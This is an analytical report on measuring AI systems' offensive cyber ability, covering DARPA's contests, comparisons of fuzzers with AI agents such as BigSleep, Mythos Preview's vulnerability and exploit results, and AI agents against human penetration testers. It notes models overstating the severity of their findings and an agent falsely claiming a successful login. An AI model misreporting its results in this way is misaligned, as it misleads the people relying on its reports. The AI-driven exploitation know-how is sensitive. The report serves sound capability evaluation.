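DARPA had planted recreations of famous flaws, including the one that the Slammer worm used, and Davidson reports that competing systems found and patched such flaws in under five minutes. Mechanical Phish detected a version of a bug in the Sendmail mail program that had been a standard example of a flaw automatic analysis could not find.

### Mayhem against people

The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference. Players in these contests prove that an attack succeeded by retrieving a hidden string. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said beforehand that any finish except last "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

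Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against 113,555 for the winner, PPP, according to the official scores from the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). The 14th team scored 73,368, less than 2% more than Mayhem, and the organisers say Mayhem was ahead of human teams many times during the game.

The narrow gap to 14th place is hard to interpret. If this game also gave points for keeping programs running, as DARPA's did, weak players would have similar scores even if their skill differed. Mayhem was also competing against human teams that had their own software. Still, six years before ChatGPT, a machine with no human help was competitive with some of the world's best hackers for parts of a two-day game.

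DECREE limits how far that result applies to real networks. It had no user accounts, stolen passwords or neighbouring machines to move to, and the secret page sat at a known address, without the randomisation that protects ordinary systems. DARPA also supplied the targets, so the systems didn't have to find them. Mayhem therefore showed that a machine could go from unfamiliar code to a working exploit by itself in 2016, at least on small programs in a very simple environment, but not that it could have broken into a company.

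### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest moved to real software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final, based on the organisers' data and the finalists' code. Several of the researchers belonged to the winning team or to other finalist teams. Seven systems, chosen from 42 entrants, ran without human help for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and DARPA announced the results in August. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

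The organisers took 24 open-source projects in C and Java, including the network analyser Wireshark and the data-transfer tool curl, and added 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old ones. In some tasks a system had to search a whole project, while in others it received a list of recent changes and had to find what they had broken. A system proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It could also submit a patch, judge whether a bug report was correct, and link related submissions.

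In the 2025 contest, proving a vulnerability earned at most 2 points and patching one earned up to 6, because DARPA wanted a defensive tool. A crash was enough proof and no exploit was required, whereas in 2016 a system had to take control of a program or steal data from it.

Early news reports, including one by Axios, said that the finalists had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. The programme manager's on-stage slides (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) give the same percentages, based on 54 flaws found and 43 patched out of 70. DARPA later revised the total to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% found and 68% patched. It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 that were found.

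Both percentages are totals for all seven finalists, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it. No single system came close to 54 flaws. Team Atlanta, the winner, found 43 according to its own report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), and even that number probably includes real flaws as well as planted ones. The same report lists 28 for the fourth-placed team, whose own paper, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025), says that six of them were previously unknown.

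Flaws that already existed in real software are better evidence of capability than flaws planted for a contest, because nobody designed them to be found. DARPA reported that the systems found 18 of these real flaws and produced 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. The finalists kept searching after the contest under a bonus scheme and had found 83 more vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

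DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost per successful submission of any kind, including a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. Carney's slides put total spending in the final at $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, including incorrect ones. The $152 figure therefore almost certainly counts duplicates, since one system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Dividing total spending by the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 per flaw, which includes patching but not the two years of development. This is about 30 times DARPA's figure, though still cheap compared with a skilled researcher's time.

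### What the language models added

All seven systems combined language models with older tools, so the results do not directly show what the models contributed. Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating the two by testing ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the 63 planted flaws. They gave each fuzz target up to six hours on 16 processor cores, repeated the test to make three runs, and counted a flaw as found if any run hit it.

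Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%), including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, and together they found 22 such flaws. If DARPA's total of 54 flaws found is right, a fuzzer that was publicly available before the contest could have found the other 32.

Most of the extra 22 flaws were behind checks that random changes almost never pass. One had to be reached through compressed data in a PDF file. If a fuzzer flips a few bits in compressed data, the file usually fails to decompress, and the program rejects it before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the source code, see that the program will decompress the data, and write a short script that builds the dangerous content and then compresses it. The finalists' models typically wrote scripts like this to generate inputs, and most of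 the teams that used models to build proofs also passed the results to a fuzzer for further mutation.

Neither approach coped with a flaw behind several layers of encryption and encoding, where the models' small errors added up. 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which the system was told which code had changed, which is a big hint, though attackers get the same one whenever a project publishes an update.

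Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra finds to the language models. Three teams that had added little besides language models to basic fuzzing still found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The proper test would be to rerun a finalist's system without its models, but nobody did this. The comparison gave the fuzzers an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues ran them only on the fuzz targets that led to a planted flaw, while the finalists had to cover all the targets. But the fuzzers might have found more than 34 flaws with a longer run or better starting files.

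Comparing the teams gives a second, rougher view. The flaw counts below come from Kim and colleagues, and the spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Spent on language models | Total spent | Main approach to finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 | Many methods in parallel |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 | Fuzzing with model-written inputs |
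| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 | Mostly language models |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 | Mostly language models, with basic fuzzing |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 | Many methods in parallel |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 | Mostly fuzzing |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $600 | $7,800 | Mostly fuzzing |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug used language models only for supporting jobs in its search for flaws, such as writing starting files for the fuzzers. It spent $1,100 on them and found 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner, which spent 27 times as much. It came sixth because it lost most of its patching points to a bug in its software. Theori took nearly the opposite approach, and its leader told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that its system would still function without the non-AI part. Theori earned the most points of any team for finding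 flaws in Java but less than half as many as 42-b3yond-6ug for finding flaws in C, although it stopped scoring partway through the contest.

Team Atlanta's own records are consistent with this. In the module that received the largest share of its language-model budget, Kim and colleagues credit ordinary fuzzing from supplied starting files with 56.8% of the verified proofs, and two generators based on language models with 6.8% and 5.9%. They warn that this method credits only the last component to create or change an input. If a model wrote a file that got past a difficult check and the fuzzer then changed one byte and caused the crash, the fuzzer gets the credit.

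Patching relied much more heavily on language models and was less reliable than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested two general-purpose patching agents on the planted flaws. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic test and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. The better finalists had lower error rates, around 16% to 21%.

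All of these results are for models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues note a jump in ability in early 2026, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A rerun with current models would probably find more than 22 extra flaws, but the baseline would still be the 34 that plain fuzzing found.

### From a contest to an attack

The results of the 2016 and 2025 finals are not directly comparable. In 2016, machines wrote exploits for 20 of 87 flaws from machine code, while in 2025 they found crashes for 54 of 63 flaws with access to the source code. The 2025 organisers also supplied 301 ready-made fuzz targets, so that part of the human work was already done, and they left five projects without fuzz targets out of the scoring. The rerun with plain fuzzers is a much better guide to what AI added, because it used the same flaws and fuzz targets as the 2025 final.

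The contests are a good test of whether a system can keep running with nobody there to fix it, and often the systems could not. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through the 2025 final, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space and their systems ran out. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only standard techniques, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three. The rankings therefore reflect engineering more than skill at finding flaws, as they did when Mayhem won even though its attack ranked sixth.

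A real attacker faces problems that neither contest included. To attack a company's server, the attacker has to find out which machines run the flawed program, get the input that triggers the flaw to them, and avoid setting off an alarm. Detection is little concern while looking for a flaw in open-source software, because the attacker can crash a private copy repeatedly without anyone noticing. Contest rules don't penalize a system for sending 1,200 copies of the same proof, but doing so against a company would alert its security team. Mayhem and its rivals did attack defended programs, but the defenders were other machines, limited to patches and simple network filters.

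Contest points also do not measure damage. A crash in a library that hardly anyone uses can earn as many points as one in software that runs in thousands of hospitals, and many crashes never become usable exploits. For a halt trigger, a strong contest result is therefore weak evidence of danger unless other evidence links it to harm. A trigger based only on whether a system can find and exploit flaws without human help would have fired on Mayhem in 2016.

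## AI systems and conventional tools tested on the same software

Zhang and colleagues could estimate what AI added to the 2025 contest because they ran plain fuzzers on the same flaws. Outside the contests, few researchers have compared AI with conventional tools as carefully. The best such comparison so far comes from Google, which runs a fuzzer and an AI agent side by side on its Chrome browser's code. Some earlier studies compared AI with conventional tools that had little chance of doing well.

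### Early tests and weak comparators

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, a think-tank report from February 2024, concluded that language models did not appear to outperform existing tools at finding vulnerabilities. Two months later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues seemed to show the opposite in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Their agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 13 of 15 publicly known flaws (87%), while the conventional tools ZAP and Metasploit exploited none.

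Neither tool was a fair comparison. ZAP is a free scanner that sends standard attack patterns to a website and checks the responses for signs of flaws, so it is of little use on other kinds of software. Metasploit can succeed only on flaws for which its collection has an exploit. Fang and colleagues also gave the agent the public description of each flaw, which neither tool can use. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15. Scanners are meant to find flaws that nobody has pointed out, and on that task GPT-4 succeeded on one flaw and the scanners on none.

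A fairer comparison would have been with a competent person who had the same descriptions, a search engine and Metasploit. If such a person could exploit 9 of the 15 (an invented figure), the marginal uplift would be 27 percentage points instead of 87. The study did show that an agent could turn a written description into a working attack by itself, which was new, but its scores of zero provide almost no information about the baseline.

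Later in 2024, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database library. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, Google's researchers could not find the same flaw in 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing. Fuzzing was at least the right kind of tool for this job, but 150 processor cores could do that much in an hour. Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, also gave the agent a hint by showing it recent changes to SQLite's code along with the developers' notes, which a fuzzer can't read.

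### Fuzzilli against BigSleep

Project Zero's later comparison, *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), avoids most of these problems. It compares the fuzzer Fuzzilli with the AI agent BigSleep on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. Google uses both to search newly added V8 code for flaws. Groß is also the lead author of the original Fuzzilli paper, so the person making the comparison had created the specialist tool and knew how to run it.

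V8 is a difficult target. To run faster, it compiles frequently used code on the assumption that the code will keep handling the same kinds of data. If the compiler wrongly removes a safety check, a web page may be able to read or change memory that it should not reach. Randomly altered JavaScript programs rarely reach this compiler, because most contain syntax errors and V8 rejects them immediately. *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer designed to find flaws in this kind of compiler.

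Fuzzilli builds programs from small instructions and translates them into JavaScript only at the end. An example in slides from the HITCON security conference creates a function that puts three copies of its input into a list and returns all but the first, then calls it with the number 13.37. Fuzzilli could change the number or the list operation, and V8 would still accept the result. Like AFL, Fuzzilli keeps programs that reach new code and mutates them further.

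BigSleep looks for bugs by reading the code. Once a day, Google prompts it to review the latest changes and write a test program for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026 because BigSleep's automatic daily review began that April.

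| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads with 441 reports, but many describe configuration and integration problems with little effect on security. Excluding those puts Fuzzilli far ahead with 178 vulnerability reports. Many of Fuzzilli's reports required no action, and the lead changes again when those are excluded. For example, ClusterFuzz filed one Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it later that day because the crash no longer occurred. Engineers had probably just fixed the same flaw under another report, which ClusterFuzz had not matched to this one because the crashes looked slightly different.

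Groß therefore chose to count actionable vulnerabilities. A report qualifies if nobody has marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and a developer has made at least one fix that refers to it. This rule removes 79% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities but only 53% of BigSleep's. He calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for BigSleep. The gap of eight could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference between two such counts is about nine if flaws turn up independently and at random.

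The rule measures what is useful to Chrome's developers, which is sensible for a company fixing its own software. It does not show that an attacker could have turned any of the 82 reports into a working exploit.

### The marginal gain over the fuzzer

BigSleep and Fuzzilli mostly found different flaws, so a tie in their counts does not by itself mean that BigSleep gives no uplift. Groß reports a 25% overlap in the bugs that the two systems reported. Because this method tends to underestimate the overlap, he also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test how far the two could overlap in theory, and found roughly 60%.

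To turn an overlap into a marginal gain, one has to know what it is a percentage of. The most natural reading is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities found by either system. The total number of distinct vulnerabilities is then:

**(37 + 45) ÷ (1 + overlap)**

BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. If 25% of all the distinct vulnerabilities were found by both systems, there are 65.6 distinct vulnerabilities, of which 16.4 are shared (the fractions arise because the percentage is rounded). Adding BigSleep to Fuzzilli then raises the number of finds from 37 to 65.6, or by 77%. At 60% overlap, the gain is 39%. If the overlap is instead a share of one system's own finds, the gain is larger.

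| Overlap as a share of | Gain over Fuzzilli at 25% overlap | Gain over Fuzzilli at 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct vulnerabilities | 77% | 39% |
| BigSleep's 45 | 91% | 49% |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 97% | 62% |

These gains are calculated here; Groß did not report them. The right-hand column is less reliable because it applies an overlap from vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to counts from six months of 2026. The counts may also leave out some flaws that both systems found, since the rule for actionable vulnerabilities drops duplicates. If both systems reported a flaw, only the first report may have counted.

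The production records probably understate the overlap, because once engineers fix a flaw that Fuzzilli reported, BigSleep can no longer find it. The 60% figure may overstate the overlap, since finding a flaw in an experiment is easier than finding it in time. If it does, the gain from running both systems is somewhere between the two columns.

Adding Fuzzilli to BigSleep yields 46% more vulnerabilities if the overlap between the tools is 25% of all distinct vulnerabilities found, but only 14% more if the overlap is 60%. Groß recommends that software companies use both.

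How much an AI system helps an attacker depends on which tools the defender already runs. Suppose Google used only Fuzzilli and fixed everything it found. An attacker who also ran Fuzzilli would find little left to exploit, but one with BigSleep could still find about 29 vulnerabilities, assuming 25% overlap. The AI would provide nearly all of the attacker's opportunities, much more than the 77% gain suggests. If Google ran both tools and fixed the flaws promptly, most of that advantage would disappear.

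Low overlap can also occur between AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a test by Echo, a security company, in which three AI models examined the same three software packages. Of the 121 potential flaws, 100 were reported by only one model and one by all three. Each model ran only once, and the projects' maintainers had not confirmed the findings, so some of the disagreement may be over false alarms. But if adding a second AI model or a second fuzzer would also turn up many new flaws, then part of BigSleep's gain comes simply from using a second tool. To measure what BigSleep itself contributes, researchers would need to add a different fuzzer to Fuzzilli and compare that gain with BigSleep's.

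Such a test would need a common budget, and Groß gives no cost comparison. Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but no similar work on BigSleep, and it has not tuned either system to find the most bugs per dollar. If BigSleep cost ten times as much to run as Fuzzilli, a fair baseline might be Fuzzilli with ten times the computing power.

Extra computing power doesn't always help, though. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* tested the Java fuzzer Jazzer on 54 vulnerabilities, and Jazzer missed 46 of them. Gondar, the team's system combining Jazzer with AI agents, produced working attack inputs for 35 of those 46. Its agents pass promising inputs to the fuzzer and use the fuzzer's results, much like the hybrids in the AI Cyber Challenge. On this software at least, more processors would not easily have matched what the AI added.

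### Flaws that fuzzers and AI systems miss

Fuzzilli mostly explores programs one mutation away from those it has kept, according to the HITCON slides. It can miss a flaw that needs several changes at once if none of them reaches new code on its own. In a conference talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith named concurrency flaws as another persistent difficulty. These occur when two operations running at the same time interfere with each other, so a program may crash once and then behave normally on the next thousand runs.

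Fuzzers also miss flaws that cause no crash, such as one BigSleep found in V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. A person or a language model can find such a flaw by reading the code and working out what the mechanism is for.

In late 2026, Anthropic tested AI on a benchmark of 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow but may keep running (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). The company's Claude Mythos 5 model rediscovered 11 of them by reviewing the code without being told the rule. It found none when it used a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine instead.

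The two zeros exaggerate the difference. Anthropic chose bugs that conventional tools are poor at detecting, and a fuzzer cannot detect a wrong answer without a rule that defines the right one. When the researchers supplied that rule, code review found 20 bugs, but fuzzing still found only one. All the methods used a language model, so the test did not include a conventional baseline.

Memory may also have helped the AI. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed up to 2024. The newer Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised (56%), compared with 15 of all 21 bugs (71%), so memory explains only part of the result.

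A much larger survey fits the same pattern but is harder to check. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that NOVA, a system built by Palo Alto Networks, found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were of types that suit fuzzers. Many of the others were access-control flaws, in which a program checks who a user is but not what that user may do. The company named none of the affected projects and validated the findings with its own pipeline. The 8% figure also depends on the software it chose, since memory flaws, which suit fuzzers, are common in C but rare in languages such as PHP and JavaScript.

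There is less evidence about what AI systems miss. Fuzzilli found roughly 21 V8 vulnerabilities that BigSleep did not report, with 25% overlap across all distinct flaws. A plausible explanation is that a fuzzer can trigger an unusual interaction between distant parts of a program without a theory about where the flaw might be, while an agent reviewing the latest changes may never check there. Language models also make small errors when an input has to be exactly right, as they did with the layers of encryption in the 2025 contest.

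AI systems and conventional tools are becoming harder to separate. Google (2024) had a language model write a new fuzz target for a function in cJSON, a small data-handling library. The new target exposed a vulnerability that an existing human-written target for the same function had missed. The fuzzer found the flaw using a target the AI wrote, so crediting either one alone would be misleading. This sort of AI help is included in a rolling baseline but not in a frozen baseline from before August 2023.

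### Old flaws and the Mythos Preview results

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published results from about a month of testing with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had made available only to selected companies and open-source developers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* summarises the results. The model worked in an isolated copy of each project, where it could read the source code, run the software and test its ideas with debugging tools.

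It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, that let anyone crash a machine remotely. This took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. In FFmpeg, a video-processing library, it found a 16-year-old flaw that every earlier fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. With no human help after the first prompt, it also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker full control without a password.

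A flaw's age shows that nobody had reported it, but not that a fuzzer with a good target and a $20,000 budget would have failed to find it. The FFmpeg example is the strongest because people had fuzzed that code. Anthropic also picked its examples from thousands of findings, so they are not typical.

Anthropic ran a more systematic test of its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. It graded the most severe result on each entry point from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over which instructions the program would run next. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each reached grade 5 once. Mythos Preview reached it on ten fully patched targets.

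Conventional fuzzing was a partial baseline here, since OSS-Fuzz had already searched these projects and their developers had fixed what it found. Ten successes in such software are better evidence than one old flaw, though they came from about 7,000 entry points, a rate of only 0.14%. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, but a comparison with another week of fuzzing would have been more informative about the baseline.

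Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides more independent evidence because it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic's model. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 security bugs, which the company fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla counted fewer than 15 false positives, and over 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one flaw in compiler code that people inside and outside the company had fuzzed extensively.

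### Unchecked findings and inflated severity

Most of Mythos Preview's reported finds have had no outside confirmation. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures compiled by Echo, which sells software security products. By 22 May 2026, the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

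The success rate probably doesn't apply to the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen the 1,900 reviewed ones at random. But even if all of the unreviewed candidates were false alarms, 1,726 real flaws would remain. A more serious problem for measuring uplift is that nobody ran fuzzers on the same projects for comparison.

The model also overstated the severity of its findings. Twenty-seven had received both an official vulnerability number and an independent severity rating. Mythos Preview had called eight of these critical, but only one kept that rating. Of the model's 27 ratings, 13 were too high and one was too low. In one case, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks in Temporal Server, but its maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal password.

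Anthropic's own check had looked much better. Contractors gave 89% of 198 findings the same severity as the model, according to Help Net Security. The difference may come from who did the rating. A contractor can confirm that the code contains a flaw, but maintainers know how people install their software and what an attacker would need beforehand. A count of flaws that the model itself rated "critical" would therefore be a poor measure of danger for a halt trigger.

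Mythos Preview's results on curl, the data-transfer tool, were less impressive. According to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, a Swedish news report, the model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers rejected four and gave the fifth their lowest severity rating. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

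Stenberg says AI tools in general are much better than traditional code analysers, and the curl project had already used several of them to remove two or three hundred bugs. AI tools had therefore added hundreds of finds over a frozen baseline of 2023 analysers, while Mythos Preview added one over a rolling baseline of the AI tools the project already used.

### From known crashes to working exploits

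Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn a crash into an exploit, which conventional tools could do only for simple flaws with weak defences. The test used 50 known vulnerabilities in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and each model had five attempts at each one. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials (72.4%), and Opus 4.6 did so in two. In 29 further trials, Mythos Preview gained partial control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on.

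Those 181 successes could have come from as few as 37 different vulnerabilities, since each was attempted five times. The difference between the two models from the same company is still very large, and chance or a small change in the prompt is unlikely to explain it.

Help Net Security lists three reasons for caution. Every trial began with a crash that somebody had already found. Anthropic had removed Firefox's sandbox, which confines code from web pages, along with other defences. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself, and nobody has independently replicated it. The missing defences matter because, in Mozilla's own project, a change it had made to Firefox's design blocked all of the agent's repeated attempts to escape the sandbox by a method that outside researchers had used in earlier years.

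It matters less that the model started from a known crash if the question is about attackers who exploit published flaws. In another test, Anthropic gave the model 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and built exploits for more than half of those, each giving an ordinary user greater control of the machine. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled researchers have usually needed days to weeks for such work. At the $2,000 a day assumed earlier for a red-team member, five days would cost $10,000, so the saving could be large even if a person would also have succeeded. An actual comparison would require researchers to try to exploit the same flaws.

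A later test, described in the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), restored the browser's defences. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It gave the model a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version's release. Some of these changes fixed security flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 had to identify these flaws and combine them into an attack.

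The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, taking 12 to 48 hours each time at a cost of about $1,000. A person only had to open a web page for the attack to read a file on their computer. To escape the sandbox, the model also had to find an unpublished flaw. It found the same one each time, so the six successes are not fully independent. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October. The successes still address much of the objection about removed defences, and the model started from something weaker than a ready-made crash. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same approach against Chrome, where it failed.

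## AI agents tested against human hackers and red teams

A skilled person using fuzzers, scanners and exploitation frameworks is a stronger baseline than any of those tools alone, because the person can plan and adapt. A fuzzer, for example, cannot decide to give up on a well-patched server and look for passwords in a shared folder instead. If an AI agent can match a skilled person with these tools, attackers who cannot hack gain that ability, and those who can may save a lot of money.

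### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professional testers $2,000 each for at least ten hours of work, and also ran several existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. The testers and agents all started with a student-level account.

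ARTEMIS is a scaffold, software that connects a language model to tools and organises its work. A supervising model assigns parts of the job to other agents, which can work at the same time. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other rotated several companies' models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. Only the first ten hours of each run counted.

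A critical flaw earned 8 points and a low-severity one earned 2, and flaws that were harder to find and exploit earned more. Participants lost some points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. The table ranks the 15 entries that found a flaw.

| Entry | Reported | Valid | Score | Rank | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tester | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 | $59 |
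| Average of the ten testers | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 | – | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 | $18 |
| OpenAI's Codex agent, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 | – |
| Lowest-scoring tester | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 | about $60 |

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but its second place depends partly on how findings were scored. One tester had 13 valid findings, four more than ARTEMIS, but ranked lower for having exploited few of them. Judging by the published list of findings, that tester would have come first and ARTEMIS third if confirming a flaw had earned as many points as exploiting it.

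The version of ARTEMIS that cost $18 an hour came seventh. The version that came second cost about as much per hour as a tester's salary. At these rates, ten hours of work cost roughly $66 per valid finding for the second-place version, $30 for the seventh-place version and $87 for the average tester. The agents' costs leave out the researcher who watched them at all times. But a client who hires a tester pays more than the tester's salary, and at the $2,000 a day assumed earlier, the average tester would cost about $360 per finding.

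ARTEMIS made more false reports than the human testers. Of the 22 reports from its two versions, 15 were valid (68%), compared with 69 of the testers' 71 (97%). In one case ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

ARTEMIS also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten human testers found. A device for controlling computers remotely let anyone take over a Windows machine through a web page, without a password. ARTEMIS worked through typed commands and struggled with the page, so it looked up the device's software online, reported two smaller problems and moved on.

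Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS get into an old Dell server whose management page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to load it. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in, while the human testers gave up. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight agents in parallel. One of the strongest human testers noted a promising directory server but never went back to it.

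Together, the testers found 49 different flaws. Most testers found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. As with Fuzzilli and BigSleep, an agent that is only as good as a person can therefore still find many new flaws, although a second person would too.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so its main difficulty was spotting flaws rather than exploiting them.

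### The same tools and different scaffolds

The agents and the testers had the same virtual machine. It ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard hacking tools, so both groups had the conventional software. The testers could also use a browser normally. Their instructions did not mention AI assistants, so some of them may have used one, in which case the human baseline would partly reflect AI help.

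GPT-5's performance on a real network depended heavily on the scaffold. It beat five of the ten testers when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. But on a standard set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A regulator who looked only at those challenges would have missed that GPT-5 placed seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent on the real network.

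Lin and colleagues designed a second version of their ARTEMIS scaffold after comparing it with one of the best testers on the same network. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited indirectly from that tester's work.

The network's staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The rules also banned deceptive emails, which the CISA red team used to get into its target in 2022. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks. Ten testers are also too few for a reliable statistical comparison. The models date from 2025, so the study is better evidence about how to compare agents with people than about what current agents can do.

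### Hacking contests with many more people

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a much larger contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Teams had 72 hours for 36 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents, so the contest mostly compares people with AI to people without it.

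AI teams had an average solve rate of 42.6% on very easy challenges and 20.1% on easy ones, compared with 19.1% and 5.9% for human-only teams. Their relative advantage was largest on medium challenges, where their solve rate was 3.89 times the human-only rate, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. Together, the AI teams solved 33 of the 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32 and the best human-only team solved all 36, but there were 958 human-only teams and only 120 AI teams, and a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional score.

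Hack The Box's headline figure is a solve rate 3.2 times higher for AI teams than for human teams. The company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 2% of the time, while human teams solve them 40% and 0.5% of the time, the ratios are 1.5 and 4, and their average is 2.75. But the AI teams' average solve rate is 31% and the human teams' is about 20%, a ratio of about 1.5.

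Many human-only teams also barely took part. More than half of those that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the average solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio was almost the same, 1.69, among the top 5% of each group, but that comparison covers only about six AI teams and 48 human-only teams.

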